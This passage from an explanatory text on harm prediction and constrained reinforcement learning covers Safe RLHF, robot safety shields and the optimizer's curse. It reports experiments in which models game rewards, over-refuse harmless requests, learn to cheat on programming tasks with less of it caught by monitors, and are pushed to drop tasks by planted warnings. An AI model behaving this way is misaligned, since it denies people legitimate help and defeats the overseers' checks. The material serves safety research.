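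Robots often fail such tasks, but the Brier score is much less informative when failures are rare. In the medicine robot's case, predicting 0 for every trip scores 0.002, while predicting the correct average of 0.2% scores 0.001996. The scores are almost identical, but the first predictor would remove the harm penalty. Cross-entropy distinguishes them because a prediction of exactly 0 gives an infinite loss at the first injury. Safety critics that use squared error have the same weakness as the Brier score, so designers should check that their estimates for rare harms haven't fallen to zero.

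### A classifier for injuries in text

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a classifier that almost never misses an injury (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The classifier filtered the output of a language model that added one sentence to three-sentence excerpts from stories, mostly fan fiction. A new sentence counted as injurious if it introduced an injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an existing injury was worse than the excerpt suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or cut, and illness and death also counted.

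More than 100 people labelled the examples, although 25 of them did over 95% of the work. The researchers tested labellers on ten examples with known answers and audited some of their later labels. Labellers could answer yes, no or unsure, and "unsure" counted as yes in training.

Injuries were rare in ordinary stories, so the researchers searched for passages likely to contain them, such as those that included the word "sliced" and mentioned a weapon but no food. This raised the share of injurious examples to 10% of the 166,210 training examples. They also repeated the injurious examples up to five times.

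Next, they collected descriptions of injuries that the classifier scored as safe and trained it on them. Contractors wrote these descriptions, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

On 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury, the final classifier missed two injuries. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, so roughly 10 out of 11 rejections were mistaken. These mistakes mattered little in a filter, because the language model could generate another sentence, and raters liked the filtered text almost as much as the unfiltered text. A penalty that used the same threshold would apply to about a quarter of harmless sentences.

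The original classifier had also missed only two injuries, so the attacks made no measurable difference on ordinary text, but they did make the classifier harder to fool. Contractors needed 26 minutes on average to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The remaining failures also seemed less blatant, though only one researcher judged this, from ten examples per classifier. The longer search times are progress, but a classifier that a person can fool in 26 minutes offers little protection against a training run that can try millions of outputs.

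Labellers disagreed about 0.39% of the ordinary examples and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. The 0.39% rate offers limited reassurance because most of the ordinary examples plainly contained no injury. The ordinary set had about one disagreement for every six injuries.

Ziegler and colleagues settled disagreements in the test data by asking a third person. A designer could instead use the share of judges who call an outcome harmful as the label, so that if three out of five do, y is 0.6 in the cross-entropy formula. This preserves uncertainty about borderline cases, but it can hide who disagrees. If three carers call the medicine robot's approach harmless and two residents call it frightening, the label is 0.4, although the residents know better than the carers whether it frightened them.

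## Building the prediction into the agent's objective

The designers of the medicine robot now have a predictor that estimates the injury probability at 0.002 for a fast trip and 0.0002 for a slow one. They can penalize the robot for predicted harm, limit its average, limit the worst cases, or block actions that look too dangerous. The robot can behave quite differently under each option, even with the same predictor.

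### A fixed price

With a fixed penalty weight λ, a fast trip is worth 10 − 0.002λ and a slow one 8 − 0.0002λ. The two are equal when λ is 2 / 0.0018, or about 1,111. The robot always drives fast below that weight, and it always drives slowly from there up to 40,000. Above 40,000, even a slow trip is worth less than staying parked, so the robot delivers no medicine.

The designers therefore need only a weight between 1,111 and 40,000. To judge whether the lower figure is reasonable, they can translate it into everyday terms. Driving fast injures about one extra person in every 556 trips. If it also delivers each dose a minute sooner, a weight below 1,111 makes the robot accept one injury in return for about nine hours of earlier medicine, spread over 556 deliveries, which few care homes would agree to. The weight must be chosen more precisely for a robot that can drive at any speed, because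 every change in the weight changes the speed it chooses.

The weight also has to allow for delay. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, harm 50 steps ahead counts for 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of what the same harm would count for now. If the robot receives its reward for speed immediately but the resident it startled falls 50 steps later, the weight needed to slow it down rises from 1,111 to about 14,400. If the reward and harm are equally delayed, discounting reduces both by the same factor and the weight needed remains 1,111.

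A safety critic can make the penalty arrive earlier, provided the critic itself discounts little. But subtracting its estimate at every step would count the same risk repeatedly. If a trip takes 30 steps and the estimate stays at 0.002, a weight of 2,000 gives the robot a total penalty of 120 for a risk that warrants 4. One solution is to penalize each rise in the estimate and reward each fall, using the same weight. Ignoring discounting, these adjustments add up to zero over a trip that ends safely and to the full penalty over one that ends in an injury.

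### A limit on the average

A designer who would rather not name a price can set a limit instead:

maximise average reward, subject to average harm ≤ limit

Suppose the limit is 0.001 injuries per trip. If the robot drives fast on a share p of its trips, its injury rate is 0.002p + 0.0002(1 − p), which reaches 0.001 when p is 44%. The average reward is then 8.89. A fixed penalty per injury can't reliably produce this mixture, because the robot always drives fast when the penalty is below 1,111 and never does when it is above.

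Training usually looks for the mixture with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes as training goes on. After each round, the algorithm sets

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured harm − limit))

With a step size of 200,000 and a starting weight of zero, the medicine robot drives fast for six rounds while the weight climbs by 200 a round. At 1,200 it switches to driving slowly. Its injury rate is now below the limit, so the weight drops by 160 to 1,040 and the robot speeds up again. It then repeats a nine-round cycle, with four rounds fast and five slow, which gives the 44%. The weight hovers around 1,111, the value at which the two speeds score equally, which economists call a shadow price.

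In every round of this example, the robot's injury rate is well above or well below the limit, and only the average over many rounds matches the intended rate. Real training adjusts policies more gradually, but it can swing back and forth in the same way.

An average, like a sum, doesn't depend on who gets hurt. If the robot drives fast only in the east corridor, the people who live there suffer about 90% of the injuries, and the care home still meets its limit.

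### Safe RLHF

Most chatbots learn from human feedback. People choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The most complete answer to a dangerous question is often also the most harmful, so helpfulness and safety can conflict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) reports that early systems used one reward model for both. Later systems trained a separate model for each and either combined their scores or used the safety model as a constraint.

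Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turned the constraint into a complete training method, and most later work builds on it. They started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that answered about half of their test prompts harmfully. The method works as follows:

1. The chatbot writes three to six different answers to each prompt.
2. Paid workers check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. For each pair of answers, they then judge separately which is more helpful and which is more harmful.
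3. The researchers train a reward model on the helpfulness choices. They train a cost model on the harm choices and the safety labels, so that a cost above zero means harmful.
4. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost, plus a safety margin, at or below zero. The algorithm alternates between updating the chatbot and updating the Lagrange multiplier.
5. Researchers look for prompts that still produce harmful answers, add them to the collection, and start again.

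After three rounds, the share of answers that workers judged harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also rated the final chatbot 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons, and 238 points higher for harmlessness, or about 80% of comparisons. Workers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when a single choice had to cover both (62%).

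Dai and colleagues also trained chatbots with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is weaker evidence against fixed weights than it looks, because in theory the best policy under the constraint is also a best policy for some fixed weight. A finer search might therefore have closed the gap. The adjustable weight has a clearer advantage in that it reaches a suitable value within one training run instead of seven.

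The method's main weakness is that it limits only the average cost of the chatbot's answers. The researchers first required every possible answer to have a cost of zero or less, but they relaxed this because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee it. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 15, the average is −0.3 and the chatbot passes, although one answer in ten is very harmful. A larger safety margin makes it harder for such a chatbot to pass but doesn't rule it out.

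### Later versions for language models

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that a changing weight guarantees safety only on average over the course of training. They keep the weight fixed and charge only for harm above the limit:

average reward − λ × max(0, average harm − limit)

This works surprisingly well for the medicine robot. With a limit of 0.001, the robot can drive fast on up to 44% of its trips without penalty. Each fast trip beyond that adds 2 to the reward and 0.0018λ to the penalty. Any weight λ above 1,111 therefore makes the robot drive fast on exactly 44% of its trips, whereas an ordinary penalty with the same weight would make it drive slowly on every trip.

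The paper's general guarantee rests on a similar argument. A policy that respects the limit incurs no penalty, so the best policy under this objective must score at least as well as any policy that respects the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a policy can gain at most R by breaking the limit, so the best policy's excess harm is at most R / λ. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy, which can't be guaranteed for a large language model.

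On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the resulting chatbot to the Safe RLHF one 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. But Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled answers, so the result doesn't show how much the new penalty contributed. The old cost model did need replacing. It rated an answer as unsafe, for example, because it told a novelist that a character without a lockpick should call a locksmith. The new chatbot has faults too. One answer that the paper presents as safe falsely states that laundering money through a business is impossible because it is illegal.

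Yes-or-no labels also discourage partial answers. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and a designer scores three possible replies from 0 to 1:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Severity of harm | Helpfulness × (1 − severity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Names the products to keep apart | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Explains how to produce the most gas | 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

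If a classifier labels the second reply harmful and every harmful reply earns zero, the chatbot learns to refuse. If the reward instead falls as severity rises, the second reply earns the most. The designer needs severity scores for this, not only comparisons between replies.

Chittepu and colleagues add a test that can stop a model's release. During training, they limit the average cost plus an allowance for uncertainty. They then score the finished model on prompts it hasn't trained on and calculate

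average cost + t × standard deviation / √(number of answers)

where t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. If the result is above zero, the method returns no model. For instance, with an average cost of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 4, a model would pass on 4,000 test answers (−0.02) but fail on 1,000 (0.06), because the smaller sample leaves too much doubt.

In 30 trials at 90% confidence, the method never returned an unsafe model. This barely supports the claim, since a method that failed 10% of the time would still have no failures in 30 trials about 4% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts don't change. More fundamentally, the researchers trained their cost model only on comparisons, which can't establish that an average cost below zero is acceptable.

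Safe RLHF trains a chatbot, a reward model and a cost model, whereas Du and colleagues train only two models. Their method relies on the penalty that developers normally apply when a chatbot drifts too far from its original version. Under this penalty, the best chatbot multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score, so the researchers can calculate the score from the change in probability, up to a constant for each prompt. They first train a chatbot on helpfulness alone and calculate the rewards from its probabilities. They then train a second chatbot directly on the harm comparisons, so that its probabilities reflect reward minus λ times cost.

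This chatbot scored better than the final Safe RLHF chatbot on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but worse on test prompts from the Safe RLHF project. The scoring used reward and cost models from that project, which may have favoured its own chatbot.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to apply the penalty without retraining the chatbot. In the version that worked best, the chatbot writes several answers and a program picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. In theory, average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search on a small set of prompts can find the lowest λ that meets the cost limit. For one model with 3 billion parameters, this was 0.6. Lower values exceeded the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF still achieved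 the best balance overall.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, changing λ made hardly any difference. The researchers attribute this to the judge merging helpfulness and harmlessness into a single assessment. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised reward and cost models. That explanation is plausible, but picking answers by their cost score may also have improved the score more than it improved safety.

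*Safe RLHF-V* takes the constrained approach to models that handle images as well as text.

### Staying within the limit during training

None of these methods stops a chatbot from breaking the limit during training. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that training with a changing weight converges without a fitted reward model, even for interactions with no fixed end. But convergence describes only the end result of training, and a robot that learns among people can hurt them before training converges.

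Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep every policy they run within the limits. They maximise

average reward + η × log(limit − average harm)

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as harm approaches the limit, which pushes the policy away. With η at 0.1 and a limit of 0.001, the medicine robot would settle at 39% fast trips instead of 44%. The method also estimates the remaining margin cautiously and never uses up more than half of it in one update. It has to start from a policy that is already safe.

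In a test on a language model, the new method never broke the limit, while a method with a changing weight broke it in 43.5% of its updates. The new method raised the model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 and the other method raised it to 2.94, so the safer method's gain was more than a third smaller.

The test was small, with eight trainable parameters and simulated judges whose answers came from the Safe RLHF project's models. The theory also suggests that scaling up would require many more human judgements. The leading term in the paper's bound requires 256 times as many to halve the permitted error, and another term grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters. This may be practical for a robot with a few adjustable settings, such as its speed and its distance from people.

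### Limits on the worst cases

An average limit treats many small harms like one large harm. Suppose a bruise counts as 1 and a broken hip as 50. One robot bruises somebody once in 100 trips, and another breaks somebody's hip once in 5,000. Both have an average harm of 0.01 per trip. A designer who cares more about the broken hip can limit

the average harm in the worst α of cases

With α at 0.1%, the first robot scores 1, because all of its worst trips end in a bruise. The second scores 10, because a fifth of its worst trips end in a broken hip.

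In their work on decoding, Chittepu and colleagues mention an earlier 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of a chatbot's costs instead of the average, because an average can miss rare but severe failures. Any tail limit needs a lot of data. In 10,000 trips, the worst 0.1% is only ten trips. The second robot would have broken about two hips, so one more or one fewer would change its score by half.

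A designer can go further and limit the worst moment:

harm ≤ limit at every step

This suits quantities such as contact force. A robot that presses on someone's hand with 300 newtons has hurt her, even if it is gentle afterward. For probabilities of injury, the limit must be above zero, because any moving robot has some chance of running into someone. Even then, a robot can reach a situation where every action breaks the limit. One solution is Vaskov and colleagues' constraint, which counts only the harm an agent adds to what a default policy would have caused.

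### Replacing dangerous actions

A block enforces a limit step by step, while the robot is moving:

if predicted risk > threshold, take the backup action instead

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024), Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm. They first trained a backup policy only to avoid collisions. They then simulated the backup policy after many random actions, recorded which runs ended in a collision within about two seconds, and trained a risk network to predict such collisions. A second policy then learned to reach targets. Whenever the estimated risk of one of this second policy's actions exceeded the threshold, the backup policy took over for that step.

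In one test, a simulated person kept reaching for random points and ignored the arm. An arm that moved at random without protection hit something every 3.4 seconds on average. With one threshold, the trained arm reached 0.79 targets per second and collided every 96 seconds. A stricter threshold doubled the time between collisions to 191 seconds but reduced the arm's speed to 0.49 targets per second. Neither collision rate would be acceptable beside a real person. In a different task, throwing balls into moving hoops, the arm averaged more than 20,000 seconds without a collision near the same simulated person, so the risk depends heavily on the robot's task.

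The main difficulty was predicting the person's movements. Kiemel and colleagues also tried checking each action with a full physics simulation instead of the risk network. An arm making random movements went more than 2,000 seconds without a collision when the simulation was given the person's next reaching target, but only 72 seconds when it had to predict the target. Unlike the risk network, the simulation was also too slow for real-time use at that range. The researchers also ran their method on a real arm, but with imaginary obstacles.

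Blocking can also leave the agent with no incentive to avoid proposing dangerous actions. The arm's reward depended only on progress towards the target, so proposing a dangerous action brought no direct penalty. With the stricter threshold, the share of actions that the backup replaced rose from 7.5% at the start of training to 16.3% at the end. This may be because reaching for targets brings the arm closer to the person than random movement does. Even so, a small penalty for each replaced action would give the robot an incentive to propose fewer dangerous actions, and the robot would then be less dangerous if the block ever failed.

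Some shields use geometry instead of a learned estimate. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024), in *Human-Robot Gym*, provide one with a set of simulated tasks in which robots lift, hammer and hand over objects with people. An action from the learning agent might last 200 milliseconds, and the shield checks it many times in that period. Each check has three steps:

1. The shield plans one short step of the intended movement, followed by a manoeuvre that brings the robot to a complete stop.
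2. It calculates the whole region that the robot and the person could each reach in that time (a reachability analysis).
3. If the two can't collide, the robot takes the short step. Otherwise it follows the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check.

The robot starts from a standstill and never takes a step without a verified way to stop, so it stays safe indefinitely. A robot that stopped before every contact could not hand anyone a tool, so a second mode slows it to 5 mm per second before contact.

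The guarantee is much stronger than any that a risk network can offer, but it depends on accurate measurements of where people are and correct assumptions about how fast they can move. In the benchmark, the simulator supplies perfect measurements unless the user adds noise. The shield also protects people only from being hit by a moving robot, so it wouldn't stop the medicine robot from frightening a resident or handing her the wrong pills. For those harms, designers still need a penalty or a constraint based on a prediction.

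### Should harm have a price?

Some people find it offensive to assign a numerical penalty to an injury, and would rather forbid the robot to cause one. Weld and Etzioni took this view when they gave their conditions priority over the user's orders.

People who favour a price can reply that everything useful carries some risk. A robot that must never injure anyone has to stay parked, and residents then suffer because they get no medicine. Every limit that affects the robot's behaviour also implies a price. The care home that allows 0.001 injuries per trip has in effect priced an injury at 1,111 units of reward, perhaps without anyone noticing. Unexamined prices can lead to avoidable injuries. Suppose one home's limit implies a price of 500 and another's implies 5,000. The first home could prevent about ten injuries by giving up the reward that the second gives up to prevent one more. A common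 price would prevent more injuries for the same total delay.

The case for forbidding harm starts from the fact that the people who benefit and the people who get hurt are different people. The resident who breaks her hip doesn't get the time that the robot saved, and she never agreed to exchange one for the other. If the penalty for harm can be traded against reward, enough small conveniences for other people can justify any injury to her. Moving the caution from one home to the other prevents ten injuries only by letting somebody else get hurt. Such a penalty also fails when the stakes rise, whereas a ban holds however large the reward is. If an urgent delivery earns enough reward, the robot will accept the penalty for an injury and drive fast past a resident who is unsteady on her feet.

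The second argument is convincing when the robot can tell that a particular person is in serious danger. It is much less convincing for a tiny risk that everyone shares, because forbidding all risk would mean forbidding the service. A designer can respect both arguments by blocking any action that puts someone above a certain level of risk and penalizing the risk that remains.

A better predictor makes this easier. Suppose the medicine robot's corridor is empty on half its trips. Fast driving then has no risk on those trips and a 0.004 probability of injury on the others, while slow driving has a 0.0004 probability when people are present. A block at 0.001 makes the robot drive slowly past people but lets it drive fast when the corridor is empty. Its average reward is 9 and its injury rate is 0.0002, both better than under the 44% policy. It still injures one person in every 5,000 trips on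 average. Someone who favours a penalty would ask whether the deliveries are worth that harm, while someone who favours a ban would first ask whether the residents had agreed to the risk.

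## What happens when harm predictions are wrong

A harm predictor can be accurate on average and still lead an agent to harm people. Suppose the medicine robot's predictor is accurate for slow driving but estimates the probability of injury from fast driving as 0.0005 instead of 0.002. With a penalty weight of 2,000, a fast trip seems worth 10 − 2,000 × 0.0005 = 9.0, compared with 7.6 for a slow one, so the robot drives fast. The true value of a fast trip is 6.0, and the robot injures ten times as many people as it would by driving slowly.

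The opposite error would have done no damage. If the predictor had put the harm from fast driving at 0.01, the robot would have driven slowly, which is the right choice. Overestimates often go unnoticed because they steer the robot away from an action, whereas underestimates draw it toward one. Raising the penalty weight can make up for the underestimate, but the weight has to be above 6,667 before the robot slows down, compared with 1,111 when the predictions are correct.

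### Why the safest-looking action is misjudged

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 equally harmful actions, and the predictor's errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero. The agent picks the action with the lowest predicted harm, which is the one the predictor underestimates most. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average size of the largest of n such errors, in standard deviations:

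(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

Suppose an agent chooses the action with the lowest predicted harm from a set of equally harmful actions, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. On average, the prediction for the chosen action will be too low by about 0.85 standard deviations for 3 actions, 1.5 for 10, 2.5 for 100 and 4.9 for a million. If all 100 actions have a true injury probability of 0.002 and the standard deviation of the errors is 0.0005, the chosen action will have a predicted probability of about 0.00075 on average.

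The problem doesn't depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof of a result that James Smith and Robert Winkler published in 2006, which carries over to harm. Let h be an action's true harm and ĥ the prediction. The agent picks action a, which has the lowest prediction, while action b is truly the least harmful. Then

h(a) − ĥ(a) ≥ h(b) − ĥ(a) ≥ h(b) − ĥ(b)

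The first step holds because b does the least harm, and the second because a has the lowest predicted harm. If the predictor is right on average about each action, the last term averages zero. So on average the predictor underestimates the harm of the chosen action or, at best, predicts it correctly.

The bias is smaller when one action is clearly safer than the rest, because the agent then usually picks that action for its safety rather than because of a prediction error. The bias also shrinks when errors are correlated across actions, since a predictor that underestimates the harm of every action by the same amount still ranks the actions correctly.

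Common checks on a predictor don't rule the problem out. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a system that assigns refugees to cities to help them find work, in which no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method trains a model on past outcomes, uses it to choose assignments and then uses a model to score them. It still estimated employment gains of around 60%. They also prove that false gains can appear even if the model is accurate and calibrated on new data, past assignments were random, and choosing and scoring use separate samples.

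Part of the explanation is that statistical methods pull estimates towards a typical value where data are scarce. A harm predictor trained this way could rate a rare and very dangerous action as ordinary. Bastani and colleagues' result also gives reason to distrust the harm rates in the synthetic HIV experiment, where the same model supplied the penalty and scored the policy. The result doesn't show that such policies are useless. After the criticism, the developers of one refugee-matching method established real gains without relying on a model's predictions.

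### When more training makes the agent worse

Selection gets stronger as training continues. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes over-optimisation as training on a score that first improves the true objective and then makes it worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A language model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed scorer rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The scorer ranks the two common answers in the right order but overrates the rare one enough to rank it first.

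Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A smaller τ means harder training:

| Training | Share of the overrated answer | Average score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Moderate (τ = 0.035) | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Hard (τ = 0.005) | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A developer who saw only the average score would keep training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that in real reward models the gap between score and true quality also grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger.

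Searching through many outputs can have the same effect without any training. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that generate several answers, discard those a safety filter rejects and return the remaining answer with the highest helpfulness score. In its toy example, 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were harmful and passed by mistake, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The helpfulness score was much noisier for the harmful answers, so a few of them scored extremely well. The share of returned answers that were harmful rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192.

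The effect was much smaller with a real language model. Wachi and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts intended to elicit harm. When they ranked the answers with the reward model from the Safe RLHF project, the share of returned answers that were harmful rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model, it fell to 6.8%. Both tests used the same answers and safety filter, so the filter's average accuracy can't explain the difference. The result depended on whether the reward model favoured the harmful answers that the filter had missed. The exact percentages are uncertain because a classifier judged which answers were harmful.

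### Telling the errors apart

Different errors call for different repairs, and a designer can often distinguish them by plotting predicted harm against harm measured in some other way:

| Error | Predicted harm | Separately measured harm | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Keeps falling | Falls, then rises | The agent's behaviour becomes narrow or strange |
| Distribution shift | Often barely changes | Jumps when the setting changes | The jump appears even if training has stopped |
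| Missed rare harm | Low and steady | Low, with an occasional severe case | Usually none before the first injury |
| False alarms | Falls | Barely changes | Task reward falls, and refusals or stops increase |

The categories overlap because training the agent changes the situations in which the predictor is used. If the medicine robot learns to take corners tightly, its predictor has to estimate harm from manoeuvres that were rare in its data. Richens and colleagues also proved that a penalty that depends only on outcomes can fail when the setting changes, however well it worked before.

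Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. The reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusal. The smallest model's reward kept rising while the quality of its answers, as rated by a much larger model, fell by about one point on a ten-point scale. By the end, the larger model classed 42.6% of the smallest model's answers as exploiting the reward.

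They also suggest calculating the rate of exploitation only among answers that earned more reward than the original model's answers to the same questions. If this rate is higher than the overall rate, training is creating new failures and not just leaving old ones in place. The rate was often higher in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

### False alarms, refusal and paralysis

If the medicine robot's predictor put the injury probability of every trip at 0.006, a fast trip would look worth −2 and a slow one −4, so the robot would stay parked. Overestimating the risk of slow trips alone would be more dangerous. If the predictor put the probability at 0.002 for both speeds, a fast trip would look worth 6 and a slow one 4, so the robot would speed up.

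In language models, false alarms often come from the wording of an answer. The cost model from Safe RLHF scored one reply as unsafe although it refused to help someone obtain sensitive government data. Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors both to words like "dangerous" and "unethical", which the refusal contained, and to training on comparisons. Five answers to a question produce ten pairs but only five safety labels, and each time a safe answer is compared with an even safer one, training raises the first answer's cost score. In their example, five answers are enough for a safe one to be scored as unsafe.

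A model trained on such a score can learn to avoid whole subjects. According to *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), earlier benchmarks showed that particular words triggered unnecessary refusals and that safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Attackers can exploit this, according to the same paper, by planting warnings in material that an agent reads to make it abandon a legitimate task.

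Ambiguous cases make the problem worse. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model's exploitation rate rose from 42.6% on clear cases to 48.1% on ambiguous ones. A reward that compared the answer with a reference answer lowered these rates to 25.5% and 30.6%. Adding a keyword check for whether the model had described the image raised them to 27.7% and 36.7%, so an unreliable extra safety signal can do harm. Larger models did better, but under the original reward even the largest (32 billion parameters) gave worse answers than before training in 54.9% of comparisons.

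One remedy is to make refusal less rewarding. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, much as in the example about cleaning products. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) mixes harmless and ambiguous prompts into safety training and gives a separate reward for helpful answers to them. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a small model to reason through risky interpretations of a request before giving a safe answer, and reports the best balance between safety and refusal among open models of similar size.

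These methods reduce the incentive to refuse, but they don't correct errors in the harm score. If a harmless answer wrongly gets a safety score of zero, multiplying that score by helpfulness still gives zero, and even a barely helpful refusal gets a higher reward.

### What rewarding misbehaviour does to a model

When a harm predictor misses a harm, the agent can repeatedly earn reward for causing it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether a model with well-established good values would resist doing so. They first trained an open OpenAI model of about 20 billion parameters to follow a written constitution, whose rules included not helping anyone cause serious harm and never gaming an evaluation.

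They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, while still penalising answers to the same requests in plain language. A cost model that failed to recognise harm in mathematical wording would create the same incentive. In models not trained on the constitution, the share of harmful answers to new maths-style requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models trained on the constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and caught up by step 120. Rewarding them for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the rise, but the share still reached 65%.

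The constitution did change how the models reasoned. The reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers included an argument that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was only a small weapon. For the model without the constitution, the share was 34%. Such arguments could serve as a warning if someone reads the reasoning.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. On one set of new tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Models trained on the constitution learned to cheat too, and automated monitors caught less of their cheating on another set of tasks.

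Most of the damage was narrow. Extreme misconduct in unrelated situations stayed near zero, although models took harmful actions somewhat more often in a test of simulated office agents. Narrow damage is less dangerous but easy to miss. An ordinary safety test would have found almost nothing wrong with the original model, because it still refused nearly all harmful requests made in plain language.

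The researchers made the rewards deliberately artificial. Half of each training batch used the maths wording, whereas the cases a real cost model misjudges might rarely come up. They also tested only one model and ran the constitution training once per version of the constitution. The experiment is strong evidence that a faulty reward can corrupt a model despite good earlier training, but weaker evidence about how quickly a typical fault would corrupt a large commercial model.

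### Pessimistic estimates

Designers can train several predictors on different samples of the data and treat disagreement as a sign of danger. Suppose five predictors all estimate the injury probability of a slow trip at 0.0002, but their estimates for a fast trip are 0.0003, 0.0004, 0.0005, 0.0006 and 0.0032. The average of these is 0.001, which gives the fast trip an estimated value of 8.0, so the robot drives fast. If the robot uses the highest estimate instead, the value drops to 3.6 and it slows down.

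Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that averaging and taking the worst case are two ends of a single formula. Written for harm penalties, it is

pessimistic penalty = β × log(average of e^(penalty / β))

The pessimistic penalty is close to the average estimate when β is large and close to the highest when β is small. With a weight of 2,000, the five penalties for a fast trip are 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 6.4. If β is 10, the pessimistic penalty is 2.3, and the robot narrowly prefers to drive fast. If β is 1, it is 4.8, and the robot slows down. The formula gives the worst average that an opponent could produce by shifting weight between the predictors, if β sets how heavily the opponent is penalized for moving away from equal weights.

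*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a simpler rule, subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the predicted reward. This works if the uncertainty is small for ordinary outputs and large for unusual ones. However, unusual outputs aren't always harmful, so a robot using this rule may avoid a safe corridor just because it was newly painted.

Ensembles also fail when their members share a mistake. If no training record includes a resident sitting on the floor, all five predictors can confidently miss her. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), chatbots trained with single reward models began to get worse after about 600 steps. Ensembles delayed this to about 900 steps but hardly improved the answers. A reward model that estimated its own uncertainty kept training stable for longer and gave the best final result, if the researchers chose a suitable weight for the uncertainty.

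### Retraining, staying close and asking a person

Another approach is to collect new labels on the agent's current behaviour and retrain the predictor. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with a small chatbot, using a larger model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training the predictor on comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the chatbot from its original version each round was most reliable, because a chatbot that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

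Retraining is a worse remedy when the errors injure people. The medicine robot's designers need evidence about fast trips to discover that the estimate of 0.0005 is wrong. In 2,000 such trips, they would expect one injury based on the predictor's estimate but would see about four. Near misses or tests with a padded dummy could provide the evidence more safely, if they resemble real trips closely enough.

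Designers can also limit how far training moves a policy from one they already understand. Wachi and colleagues prove a bound for systems that filter answers. Let κ be the harmful share of the answers that pass the filter before any selection, and let C be the average factor by which selection has raised the probability of the answers it returns. The harmful share afterwards is at most

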